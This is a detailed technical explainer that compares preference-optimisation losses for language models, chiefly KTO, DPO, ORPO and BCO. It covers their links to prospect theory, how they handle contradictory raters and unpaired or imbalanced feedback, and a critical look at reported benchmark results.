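### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues define a family of losses that share this structure, which they call human-aware losses, or HALOs. A loss belongs if one can write it as

average of a · v( r(x, y) − average of r(x, y′) ) + C

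Here r is the log-ratio of policy to reference model, possibly multiplied by a normalising factor. The inner average, taken over some distribution of other responses y′, is the reference point. The value function v must be non-decreasing. The sign and size of a can vary between examples, and C depends only on the data. Apart from r, only the distribution of y′ may depend on the policy or the reference model.

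DPO qualifies if the rejected response is taken as the reference point. The distribution of y′ then puts all its probability on that response, the normalising factor is β, v is log σ, a is −1 and C is zero. In effect, DPO assumes that a person judges the chosen response by how much better it is than the rejected one, while KTO assumes that a person judges each response against everything the policy might write.

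Under this definition, a loss must have the same value whenever the policy and the reference model are the same model, whichever model that is, because every log-ratio is then zero. DPO meets this condition, since its loss is then always 0.693. ORPO doesn't, because in the running example with λ = 0.1, its loss is 0.857 with the reference model's log-probabilities and 0.805 with the policy's. The SFT term alone would break the condition, since it measures how likely the chosen response is, not how much likelier it has become.

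Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether being a HALO matters by comparing two HALOs with two other losses on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The HALOs were DPO and a version of PPO trained on fixed data, with a reward of +1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones. The HALOs did at least as well as the other losses at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. The experiment can't show that the shared definition explains the difference, because it compared only two losses of each kind and the losses also differ in many other ways. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't claim that HALOs are always better.

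The definition is also very broad, requiring neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity. Even the linear version of KTO, which nearly failed the BBH reasoning tasks, is a HALO. ORPO does not meet the definition because it has no reference model to measure gains from, and this does not show that it is a worse loss or a poorer description of people.

### How closely KTO follows the psychology

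KTO's default settings keep the reference point and change most of the rest.

| | Measured for money | KTO by default |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an outcome | Dollars won or lost | Log-ratio of policy to reference model |
| Sensitivity at a distance of 50, relative to a distance of 1 | 63% | 3% |
| Weight of losses relative to gains | 2.25 | 1 |
| Distortion of probabilities | Yes | None |

The second row compares the slopes of the two curves, with KTO at β = 0.1. The exponent that made the measured human curve unsuitable for training gives it an infinite slope at the reference point, where every response starts. KTO's logistic curve has a finite slope there and keeps the same general shape, flattening out in both directions. But it levels off almost completely, whereas the human curve stays close to a straight line on each side of the reference point. No value of β makes the two curves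 match, because the slope of the human curve declines slowly at every scale.

KTO also has no loss aversion by default, because both class weights are 1. Its losses are asymmetric and reflect loss aversion, as Raheja and Pochhi say they do, only if the developer sets the weights that way. After correcting for unequal numbers of examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues usually recommend weighting desirable responses 1 to 1.5 times as heavily as undesirable ones, since most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. They make an exception for tasks such as preventing toxic output. In their experiments on UltraFeedback, weighting undesirable responses twice as heavily, which is close to human loss aversion, cut the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5. Weighting desirable responses twice as heavily cut it to 45.3.

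Even unequal weights would not quite be loss aversion, because they depend on the label, while loss aversion depends on which side of the reference point an outcome falls. A desirable response with an implicit reward of −3 lies below a reference point of 1, so prospect theory would treat it as a loss, but KTO still gives it the weight for desirable responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the weights match loss aversion only once training has moved all desirable responses above the reference point and all undesirable ones below it.

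The first row of the table is the hardest to defend. The students could see how many dollars they stood to win, but an annotator reading a text doesn't know how much likelier it has become since training began. DPO's derivation links the log-ratio to a hidden reward only for the optimal policy. During training the policy has not yet reached that optimum, so the log-ratio mostly reflects what the model has learned so far.

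Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text". They chose the name "human-aware" by analogy with hardware-aware software, which is designed around a machine's limits, and they do not claim that a simple loss captures human behaviour. They also conclude that no single loss is best in every setting.

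A simpler explanation for KTO's results is that its fading gradient keeps it from fitting many wrong labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues give this as one reason for KTO's success, and their ablation supports it over the idea that KTO works because it resembles human judgment. The linear variant keeps 100% of its slope at any distance, which is much closer to the human 63% than standard KTO's 3% is, yet it did far worse on both reasoning benchmarks. The evidence so far suggests that KTO's differences from the human data help its performance, but one ablation on one model isn't conclusive, and nobody in this comparison trained with the measured human curve itself.

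### Adding the distortion of probability

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, bring in the weighting function that KTO left out. Online training, in which the policy keeps generating new responses for feedback, usually beats offline training on a fixed dataset. They argue that this is because people have a distorted sense of what a model is likely to write, and fresh samples from the policy come closer to this perceived distribution than old data from other models.

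They assume that the distortion has the same shape for text as for money, and from this they derive a rule for discarding tokens so that the rest follow the perceived distribution. They then prove that clipping is a limiting case of this rule. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one round, and its inventors introduced it to keep training stable. It is used in PPO and in GRPO, a simpler relative that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

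Liu and colleagues use this to build "humanline" versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO, with two changes. Every few steps, they replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. They also clip each token's ratio of policy to reference probability to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss. Liu and colleagues note that SimPO can't have a humanline version because both changes need a reference model. The same is true of ORPO.

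Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on instruction-following data and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. Online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training, and the humanline versions matched online training using only the offline data. On mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with humanline GRPO needed new samples 1/64 as often as one trained with ordinary online GRPO, and both reached 59.3% accuracy.

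The results provide less evidence about psychology. Most of the improvement on instruction-following came from updating the reference model. Liu and colleagues justify that step by saying that the standard for judging a model rises as the model improves, which concerns the reference point, not distorted probabilities. Clipping produced the rest, but it replaces the measured curve with a plain cut-off, whose range they chose by trying several. It also stops the gradient on extreme tokens, so the gains are again compatible with the simpler explanation. The mathematics result is hard for the theory to explain too, because a program checked the answers and no human perception was involved, though Liu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning is still in human language. They list the extension from money to text as an untested assumption, and warn that the method does not make up for poor data.

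### Preference and satisfaction

Ethayarajh and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to consider how much people value responses, not only which ones they prefer. They prove that adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt changes how people value the responses if the reference point stays fixed, even though it makes no difference to DPO.

The DPO example had two such sets of rewards, 5.2 and 4.4 in the first case and −4.8 and −5.6 in the second. Both imply that 69% of people prefer the chosen response. With a reference point of zero and β = 0.1, KTO's value function gives 0.63 and 0.61 in the first case and 0.38 and 0.36 in the second. People would be content with either response in the first case and disappointed with both in the second. Pairwise data can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

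This is a real limit of pairwise feedback, but it is a weaker argument for KTO than it looks. The definition of a human-aware loss uses an average reward as the reference point. If every reward for a prompt rose by 10, that average would also rise by 10, and the values would not change. The theorem holds only because it fixes the reference point. When the data are preference pairs split in two, KTO has no more information about satisfaction than DPO. A separate thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each response could supply that information.

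### When raters contradict each other

Suppose that a question has only two possible answers, A and B, and that 60% of raters prefer A. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8. Averaged over the raters, DPO's loss is lowest when σ(m) = 0.6, where m is the scaled margin of A over B. Solving for the policy gives

π(A) / π(B) = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β) · π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)

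At β = 0.5, the first factor is 1.5² = 2.25 and the second is 0.25, so the ratio is 0.5625. The best DPO policy therefore gives A a probability of 0.36, which means it usually gives the answer that most raters rejected. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the reference model favours the minority's answer strongly enough.

How strongly the reference model would have to favour B depends on β. At β = 0.1, the first factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, so the reference model would have to favour B by more than 57 to 1. With the reference model above, the best policy would give A a probability of 0.94. For whole paragraphs, a ratio of 57 is easy to reach, since six extra tokens at an average log-probability of −0.8 are enough. But it hardly matters which of two exact paragraphs is more likely, because the policy will almost never generate either. The theorem is more relevant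 to short answers, or broad kinds of answer such as agreeing and refusing.

KTO treats each judgment as two labels. For 60% of raters A is desirable and B undesirable, and for 40% the reverse. With equal class weights, and with s for the logistic function of a response's scaled distance from the reference point, the average losses are

for A: 0.6 · (1 − s) + 0.4 · s = 0.6 − 0.2 · s

for B: 0.4 · (1 − s) + 0.6 · s = 0.4 + 0.2 · s

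The first falls as A becomes more likely and the second falls as B becomes less likely, whatever probabilities the reference model assigns. So every KTO update in this example moves probability towards the majority's answer.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that KTO has better worst-case outcomes when feedback is contradictory. The comparison is somewhat uneven because it compares where DPO ends up with the direction in which KTO moves. DPO also moves towards the majority here, raising the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.36. It stops there because moving further would increase the KL penalty by more than the gain in reward, and an exact solution of the RLHF objective would stop there too. A developer who trusts the raters more than the reference model can lower β.

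The guarantee also needs equal class weights, as Ethayarajh and colleagues state. If undesirable responses had a weight of 2.25, as loss aversion in people would suggest, the average loss for A would rise with s instead of falling, so KTO would push both answers down. At the start of training in this example, this would, on net, move probability from A to B, against the majority's preference.

The theorem concerns raters who disagree about one pair, although Ethayarajh and colleagues describe it as being about intransitive feedback. On the three-way cycle described earlier, where each preference has 60% support, each response's labels would cancel out under KTO. DPO would fit equal scores to the three responses, so neither method would have an advantage.

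### What happens to minority views

The same example shows how each method divides probability between the answer a majority prefers and the one a minority prefers. The table lists A's probability under each method's best policy, starting from a reference model that assigns it 0.2. The ORPO calculation assumes single-token answers so that length normalisation has no effect.

| | 60% prefer A | Everyone prefers A |
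|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.36 | 1 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| IPO, β = 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 0.59 | 1 |
| KTO, equal class weights | Approaches 1 | Approaches 1 |

The values of β in DPO and IPO are not directly comparable, because IPO's reward can never exceed 1. Still, at both settings, IPO keeps the reference model's favoured response ahead when 60% of raters prefer the other one. At β = 0.5, this happens even when the raters are unanimous. The protection against overfitting that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wanted also preserves whatever the reference model already favoured.

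ORPO comes closest to the actual division of opinion. Its SFT term trains on A for the 60% of raters who chose it and on B for the other 40%, and on its own would reproduce those shares exactly. The preference term pulls the result slightly towards an even split. This holds only if the dataset contains both sides of the disagreement. With one judgment per prompt, ORPO would learn only the answer that rater chose.

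KTO has no balance point. Majorities of 51% and 99% lead to the same policy, and the size of the majority affects only how fast training reaches it. In practice, the push away from B weakens as B becomes rare, and training ends before B disappears. Always answering A is right if a developer wants to please as many people as possible with each answer, since it satisfies 60% of people, while answering A 60% of the time satisfies 52% on average. But it disappoints the same 40% every time. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that such a rule conflicts with many theories of fairness, including that of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. By that standard, an even split between A and B would be better.

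They also warn that people's preferences adapt to the models they use, so models that always follow the majority could make preferences more uniform over time. That majority may not be a majority of the public, since the people who labelled the common datasets do not represent the wider population. DPO at a low β carries much the same risk (see the 0.94 in the table). Raheja and Pochhi cite research which found that under-represented groups lose the most when a policy collapses onto the most popular responses.

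None of these losses takes into account who gave each judgment, so a model trained with them can't learn that different people prefer different responses. One remedy is to train separate models for different groups. Ethayarajh and colleagues think KTO could help with that, because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is cheaper to collect than a comparison, including from people missing from existing datasets.

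## Training on unpaired and imbalanced feedback

Chatbot users rarely see two answers side by side, but many services let them rate each answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. KTO can train directly on these ratings. However, most of the evidence that this works comes from preference pairs that researchers split into separately labeled answers, and those labels are probably easier to learn from than real ratings.

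### Where single labels come from

Besides thumbs ratings, developers can get labels from automatic checks. A program can test whether code runs or whether an answer matches the known one, and a safety filter can flag a response. Developers can also turn graded ratings into labels by setting a threshold. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, for example, responses have helpfulness scores from 0 to 4. Jung and colleagues counted a 4 as a thumbs-up and everything lower as a thumbs-down. This treats a 3 and a 0 alike, so Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to scores far from the threshold.

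Some methods need no ratings. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* treats one user's data as positive examples and other users' data as negative ones. Training directly on these labels would penalize the model for knowledge that all users want it to have. The method therefore borrows from positive-unlabelled learning, which treats the other users' data as a mixture of positive and negative examples.

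### What splitting a pair loses

The standard research datasets consist of preferences, so researchers who want single labels usually split the pairs. Suppose we have an easy prompt and a hard one, with two responses each, and could measure the quality of every response out of ten:

| Response | Quality | Label from splitting the pair | Label from a threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, better response | 9 | Desirable | Desirable |
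| Easy prompt, worse response | 7 | Undesirable | Desirable |
| Hard prompt, better response | 4 | Desirable | Undesirable |
| Hard prompt, worse response | 2 | Undesirable | Undesirable |

Splitting preference pairs into separate examples for KTO can mark a response of quality 4 as desirable because it was preferred to a worse one, and a response of quality 7 as undesirable because a better one was preferred to it. When both responses in a pair are poor, DPO's loss allows both to become less likely, which may be what the developer wants, but KTO's loss penalises a drop in the likelihood of the one marked desirable.

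The threshold gives more sensible labels, but they only indicate which prompt was easier. At the start of training, KTO would push up both responses to the easy prompt equally and push down both responses to the hard prompt equally, so the model would not learn which response to either prompt is better. The probability taken from the two responses to the hard prompt would go to unrated responses, some of which may be worse.

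We can split each quality score into a prompt term and a response term, which gives 8 ± 1 for the easy prompt and 3 ± 1 for the hard one. Subtracting within a pair cancels the prompt term, just as β log Z(x) cancels in DPO, and leaves 2 in both cases. A thumbs rating reflects the sum of the two terms. KTO's reference point can't separate them, because every example in a microbatch shares it and it measures how far the policy has moved, which has little to do with how hard a prompt is.

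Splitting a ranking of three or more responses into pairs can label the same response both desirable and undesirable. If A beats B and B beats C, the three pairs give B one label of each kind. With equal class weights these labels cancel, so B contributes nothing to KTO training.

### Weighting the rarer label

Real feedback is seldom balanced. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the class weights so that

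1 ≤ λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) ≤ 1.5

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, this means λ_U = 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. Before training, every example has the same gradient factor, so without weights the undesirable responses would supply ten times the total push. Setting λ_D to 10 makes the totals equal, and setting it to 15 gives the desirable side half as much again. The balance is exact only at the start, since the factors change as responses move away from the reference point.

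The range is a rule of thumb from experiments. On imbalanced samples of HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant and SHP (a dataset of preferences inferred from Reddit votes), a ratio of 4:3 in favour of desirable responses worked best, whichever label was rarer. On imbalanced UltraFeedback data, 1:1 worked best, which agrees with the balanced UltraFeedback runs, where raising λ_D lowered the BBH score. Nobody has explained why the best ratio differs between datasets, so 1:1 seems a reasonable place to start.

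Weights balance the influence of desirable and undesirable examples, but they add no information. With weighting, a single response wrongly marked desirable counts as much as ten or more undesirable ones. Small batches are also a problem. A batch of eight random examples from this dataset has a 47% chance of containing no desirable ones, in which case the update only makes responses less likely. With 32 examples, the batch size that Ethayarajh and colleagues used, the chance is 5%.

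When trained with no undesirable examples and β = 0.01, KTO averaged 29.6 across six benchmarks, against 29.7 for SFT on the same responses. The similar scores make sense because with a small β the gradient factor hardly changes during training, so every desirable response gets nearly the same weight, as in SFT.

### Does KTO need hidden pairs?

When researchers split a preference pair into separate examples, both stay in the dataset, so KTO could still benefit from the pairing even though its loss doesn't compare the two. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this by randomly discarding increasing shares of the desirable examples before training Llama-7B. Even after they discarded 90% and set λ_D to 13.33 to compensate, KTO still outperformed DPO.

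This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Of every 1,000 original pairs, 100 remained intact, and KTO may have learned a good deal from those. The comparison was also easy to match, because in the same paper's main comparison, preference training of any kind barely improved models of up to 7 billion parameters over SFT.

A stricter test kept only one response per prompt, so that no pairs remained. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the responses that SFT would have used as targets:

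| | Win rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no preference training | 52.5% | 48.8–56.2% |
| DPO | 60.0% | 56.3–63.7% |
| KTO, all responses | 65.2% | 61.6–68.8% |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 63.1% | 59.5–66.7% |

Keeping one response per prompt removed 72% of the training data, so the average prompt had contributed between three and four labelled examples. KTO's score fell by only about two points. Its 3.1-point lead over DPO is about one standard error if we treat the two estimates as independent, so the evidence that KTO is about as good as DPO on far less data is stronger than the evidence that it is better.

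In a repeat of the test on UltraFeedback with Zephyr-SFT, KTO scored 50.0 on GSM8K and 49.9 on BBH with one response per prompt, compared with 53.5 and 52.6 with both responses. DPO scored 40.0 and 44.1, so KTO didn't need both responses to outperform it on these benchmarks.

But the labels still came from comparisons. Someone had judged each remaining response against another answer to the same prompt before the researchers removed that other answer, so hard prompts were as likely as easy ones to supply a desirable example. Thumbs ratings collected one at a time don't control for prompt difficulty in this way, and neither experiment shows how KTO would perform without that control.

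### Binary classifier optimization

Jung and colleagues designed binary classifier optimization (BCO), described earlier, for the same kind of data. Its reference point is the midpoint between the average rewards of the two classes. BCO calculates each average separately, so the midpoint doesn't shift towards the more common label. A moving average keeps the midpoint stable from batch to batch.

Their main objection to KTO is that its reference point can't go below zero. Suppose the responses in the dataset came from the reference model. The average implicit reward of these responses is then −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero before training and negative as soon as the policy changes. The average reward therefore falls when the policy learns anything, and KTO's reference point can't fall with it.

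The effect shows up in the gradient. Say that at β = 0.1 the implicit reward of a desirable response has fallen to −5 and that of an undesirable one to −15:

| Loss and reference point | Factor, desirable | Factor, undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| KTO, 0 | 0.0235 | 0.0149 |
| Classifier loss, 0 | 0.0622 | 0.0182 |
| BCO, −10 | 0.0378 | 0.0378 |

With its reference point at zero, KTO pushes the desirable response up about 1.6 times as hard as it pushes the undesirable one down. Overall, this pulls rewards back towards zero and the policy back towards the reference model. The classifier loss is more imbalanced, with a ratio of 3.4. Setting the reference point at the midpoint removes the imbalance. The imbalance may be why the concave version of KTO did so badly in the ablation described earlier.

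Jung and colleagues used HelpSteer2 to compare the methods on ratings instead of split pairs. They trained DPO with the higher-scored response to each prompt as the chosen one, and trained KTO and BCO on the same prompts with thresholded labels. With GPT-4o as judge, BCO beat DPO on all four models, which ranged from 3 to 8 billion parameters, while KTO beat DPO only on the smaller ones. The shared hyperparameters may have hurt KTO's results, since KTO tends to need a higher learning rate than DPO.

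For every method, the researchers also dropped prompts whose two responses had equal scores, because DPO can't learn from them. Only KTO and BCO could have used this data, which a developer with real ratings would keep.

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), another loss with a separate term for each response, can learn from explicit scores as well as preferences. But Jung and colleagues point out that it needs several responses to each prompt, so it can't learn from ordinary thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

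### When the hard prompts collect the thumbs-down

The first version of the BCO paper, from 2024, includes a test closer to real ratings. Jung and colleagues took the UltraFeedback responses of a single model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and counted a response as a thumbs-up only if it scored 5 for helpfulness. Chat prompts then had a fairly even mix of labels, but question-answering prompts had mostly thumbs-down, so the problem in the two-prompt example also occurs in a real dataset.

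Their remedy reweights the thumbs-down examples so that both classes have the same mix of prompts. For example, a dataset might have 100 chat prompts, with 50 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, and 100 question-answering prompts, with 10 thumbs-up and 90 thumbs-down. Chat makes up 83% of the thumbs-up set but only 36% of the thumbs-down set, so each chat thumbs-down gets a weight of 0.83/0.36, or about 2.3. Each question-answering thumbs-down gets 0.26. The weighted thumbs-down set then has the same five-to-one ratio of chat to question-answering prompts as the thumbs-up set. Real prompts don't divide neatly into two groups, so they estimated the weights with small classifiers that predict the label from the prompt alone.

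They trained StableLM-2, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, and measured how often its answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's:

| Loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Classifier loss alone | 12.2% |
| With the midpoint | 13.8% |
| With reweighting | 14.8% |
| With both | 16.2% |

The gains are small, but KTO failed to align StableLM on two of the three datasets made this way, the two with responses from Llama 2 models. Jung and colleagues suspect that KTO needs a stronger base model when the prompts differ between labels. KTO's success on split pairs may therefore not carry over to ratings.

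Reweighting has a drawback too, because it makes the model learn less from the prompts on which it does worst. In the two-prompt example, the hard prompt has no desirable response, so both of its examples would get a weight of zero. The version of the paper published in 2025 defines BCO without reweighting.

### Diffusion language models

Most language models generate text from left to right, so the probability of a response is easy to calculate as a product of token probabilities. A diffusion language model starts with every token masked and fills in many masks at each of several steps. The probability of its response is not a simple product, so neither DPO nor KTO can compute its implicit reward directly.

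*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* replaces the log-probability with an estimate of its evidence lower bound (ELBO). To get one sample, the researchers mask a random number l of the response's L tokens, have the model predict them, and multiply the sum of their log-probabilities by L/l. They average four or eight samples per response. The implicit reward is the policy's estimate minus the reference model's. Both estimates use the same random masks, so much of the noise cancels.

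Besides slowing training, the remaining noise biases the estimated value, because the logistic function is nonlinear. Suppose a response's true reward is 10 above the reference point, but the estimated difference is equally likely to be 0 or 20. At β = 0.1, the value should be σ(1) = 0.731, but the average of σ(0) and σ(2) is 0.690. The paper proves that this bias shrinks as the noise decreases, and recommends spreading the samples over different amounts of masking.

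ELBO-KTO uses the average reward of the examples in the batch as its reference point. This average needs no mismatched examples and, like BCO's midpoint, can fall below zero. Using it raised win rates by 5 to 9 percentage points in three settings, compared with using no reference point. Unlike BCO's midpoint, the batch average depends on the mix of labels. It is −2 for one response with a reward of +2 and one with a reward of −6, but drops to −5.3 when there are ten responses at −6 for every one at +2.

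The researchers applied ELBO-KTO to LLaDA-8B-Instruct. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the trained model beat the original in 65.9% of comparisons on a mixed dataset of about 13,500 training examples and 62.3% on UltraFeedback. LLaDA-1.5, trained on about 350,000 pairs with a DPO-style loss, scored 57.2% and 60.3%. As the researchers acknowledge, this is weak evidence about whether pairs or single labels work better, because LLaDA-1.5 learned from different data. The researchers did not train a DPO-style model on the same examples, and the single labels again came from preference data.

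When ELBO-KTO was tested on imbalanced labels with the class weights set to a 1:1 ratio, removing desirable examples hurt performance much more than removing undesirable ones. This qualifies the finding that KTO can do without 90% of its desirable examples. KTO still outperformed DPO without them, but they might have improved its results further.

### Feedback that never came in pairs

Wang and colleagues used KTO with labels made by automatically checking answers against known ones. They had Qwen3-8B answer factual questions with its reasoning mode on and off. A reasoned response counted as positive if it was right and the answer without reasoning was wrong, and as negative in the opposite case. This left 4,830 positive and 2,143 negative examples. The rule excludes questions that the model got right or wrong both ways, so it controls for difficulty much as paired data does.

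KTO's results against SFT were mixed. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, KTO was about one percentage point more accurate than SFT for two Qwen3 models. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, KTO was less accurate than SFT, scoring 8.5% against 10.9% on NQ-Open and 28.5% against 36.1% on science questions. The comparison did not include DPO.

Users also give feedback through their follow-up messages. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains on these messages. One test checked whether irrelevant follow-ups would mislead the model. When a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the second message gave the email a training signal close to zero.

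Relevant reactions can also mislead. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied small models that did tasks for simulated users and were trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In one setup, a separate model judged success from the user's reaction. On a customer-service benchmark, the judge read the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer, unable to see whether the task had been done, had thanked the agent. In 97 two-week runs on a shopping benchmark, models tended to end up worse when a higher share of the accepted attempts were failures (rank correlation −0.81).

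Kongsilp trained with SFT and DPO, so KTO might have performed differently. But KTO tolerates wrong labels best when the errors are random, and the errors here were systematic. Real users' reactions may be no easier to interpret. When Kongsilp used a 32-billion-parameter model to label reactions from real chatbot conversations, the model marked about half of those in one dataset as unclear.

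## Results of ORPO and KTO measured against DPO

The ORPO and KTO teams each reported that their method beat DPO, and each trained most of the DPO models used in its comparisons. Later tests by other researchers support these claims more strongly on mathematics than on chat.

### What ORPO's inventors found

Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with DPO on three sizes of OPT, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size with SFT alone, with SFT followed by DPO, and with ORPO. An OPT-1.3B reward model, which they had trained on the same preference data, then picked the better of two responses to each test prompt. The table shows how often it picked ORPO's response.

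| | HH-RLHF: against DPO | HH-RLHF: against SFT | UltraFeedback: against DPO | UltraFeedback: against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 41.7% | 84.0% | 48.8% | 73.2% |
| OPT-350M | 49.4% | 82.7% | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.9% | 78.0% | 57.8% | 69.4% |

ORPO lost to DPO on the smallest model, tied on the middle one and won on the largest. Hong and colleagues conclude that ORPO's advantage over DPO grows with model size. But from the 350-million-parameter model to the 1.3-billion-parameter model, ORPO's win rate against SFT fell while its win rate against DPO rose. This can happen only if DPO's advantage over SFT shrank.

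We can estimate DPO's win rate against SFT from ORPO's win rates against both. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's log odds of beating SFT equal ORPO's log odds of beating SFT minus ORPO's log odds of beating DPO. For OPT-1.3B on HH-RLHF, that is 1.27 − 0.89 = 0.38, a win rate of 59%. The same calculation gives 88% for the smallest model and 83% for the middle one. On UltraFeedback, the estimates are 74%, 80% and 62%, from the smallest model to the largest. The rise in ORPO's win rate over DPO with model size may therefore be due more to a weak DPO run at 1.3 billion parameters than to ORPO.

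Hong and colleagues trained DPO with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the default that Ethayarajh and colleagues give for DPO on a model with 8 billion parameters. The evaluation loss usually began to rise in the third epoch, so they mostly kept the checkpoint from the first or second. They sampled responses three times, and the win rates against DPO had standard deviations below 0.8 points, which reflect randomness in sampling but not in training.

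On the larger Phi-2, ORPO scored far higher than DPO, but this shows little because the DPO run had hardly changed the model. ORPO scored 6.35% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 0.78% for SFT followed by DPO. On the first version of AlpacaEval, which compares responses with those of the older and weaker text-davinci-003, ORPO scored 71.8%. DPO scored 50.6%, barely above the 48.4% for SFT alone, and each score has a standard error of nearly 2 points.

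The Llama-2 experiment gives no usable comparison with DPO, because the outputs of the model trained with SFT and then DPO could not be evaluated. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that ORPO learns quickly from limited data. But the model trained with SFT alone failed in the same way, so the problem arose before DPO. ORPO with λ = 0.2 is mostly SFT on the same chosen responses, which suggests a fault in the setup of the separate SFT run. The ORPO model scored well on AlpacaEval 2, with 9.44% against 4.96% for Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and 7.70% for the 13-billion-parameter version.

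For Mistral 7B, Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with Zephyr-β, a model that others had trained from Mistral using SFT on UltraChat and then DPO on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, Zephyr-β scored 10.99%, and Mistral-ORPO-β, the better of the two ORPO models, scored 12.20%. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so the difference could be due to chance. The training data also differed, because Mistral-ORPO-β was trained on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. Mistral-ORPO-α, which was trained on the original version, scored 11.33% on AlpacaEval 2. On the first AlpacaEval, it scored 87.9%, below Zephyr-β's 90.6%.

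ORPO therefore roughly matched Zephyr, a competent DPO model, without the UltraChat data and after a single epoch. This is stronger evidence for ORPO than its wins over the DPO models in the same paper, because Zephyr's developers had good reason to train their model well.

### What KTO's inventors found

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four Pythia models and three Llama models, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, on a mixture of HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant and SHP. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those that would have been SFT targets, based on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. SFT followed by KTO did about as well as SFT followed by DPO at every size.

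KTO had its clearest advantage over DPO when Ethayarajh and colleagues skipped SFT. It then beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters after correction for multiple comparisons. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models, so they suggested that a model needs a minimum capacity for the choice of method to matter. DPO normally starts from an SFT model, so these runs test it outside its intended use, but they are relevant to a developer who wants to drop the SFT stage. On the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models, KTO did about as well without SFT as with it, which was not true of any other method tested.

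They also trained Zephyr-SFT on UltraFeedback for one epoch with each of the three methods:

| | SFT model | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 47.5 |
| TydiQA (multilingual questions) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 38.5 |

On GSM8K, KTO scored 53.5, DPO 40.0 and ORPO 36.5. KTO also led on AlpacaEval 2, with 12.5% against 7.8% for DPO and 5.0% for ORPO. KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K is between two and three standard errors if the test used 200 questions, as the scores suggest.

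On all six tests, DPO and ORPO both scored within 2.5 points of the SFT model they started from, as if training had barely changed it. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally used DPO's default learning rate for every method, which is a sixteenth of the rate Hong and colleagues used for ORPO. They also started ORPO from an SFT model, whereas Hong and colleagues designed it to start from a pretrained model that hadn't been through SFT. ORPO's poor scores here may reflect these choices more than its loss function.

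KTO's inventors say the same learning rate was too low for KTO, so the rate cannot have favoured it. The batch size may have favoured it, because Ethayarajh and colleagues used batches of 32, which for KTO appears to mean 32 single responses instead of 32 pairs. One epoch would then give KTO twice as many updates as DPO. But the extra updates can explain only a small part of KTO's lead, because most of it remained in the test with one response per prompt described earlier, where KTO still scored 11.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

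### The human evaluation of KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues also had people judge the models, which few studies in this area have done. They took 256 multi-turn prompts from OpenAssistant's test set and generated replies with two Mistral 7B models, one trained with DPO and one with KTO. Workers at an outside annotation service chose between each model's reply and the one in the dataset. The workers skipped questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons for each model.

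The KTO model won 72.9% of comparisons judged by people (90% interval ±5.3 points), and the DPO model won 62.1% (±5.7 points). The difference of 23 wins is significant at the 5% level. When GPT-4 had judged the same kind of test, the win rates had been 65.2% and 60.0%, which is not a significant difference.

This small experiment provides good evidence for KTO. The workers never compared the two models' replies with each other, and the intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for random variation between training runs. Both models also used DPO's learning rate. The result applies only to everyday conversation because the workers skipped the technical questions.

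In the same evaluation, GPT-4 agreed with individual human judgments in 68.7% of cases for KTO and 65.9% for DPO. If GPT-4 and the workers had chosen independently, each favouring the model's reply as often as they did overall, they would have agreed about 57% and 52% of the time. GPT-4's choices therefore partly reflect what people prefer, but its agreement with them on any single reply is weak.

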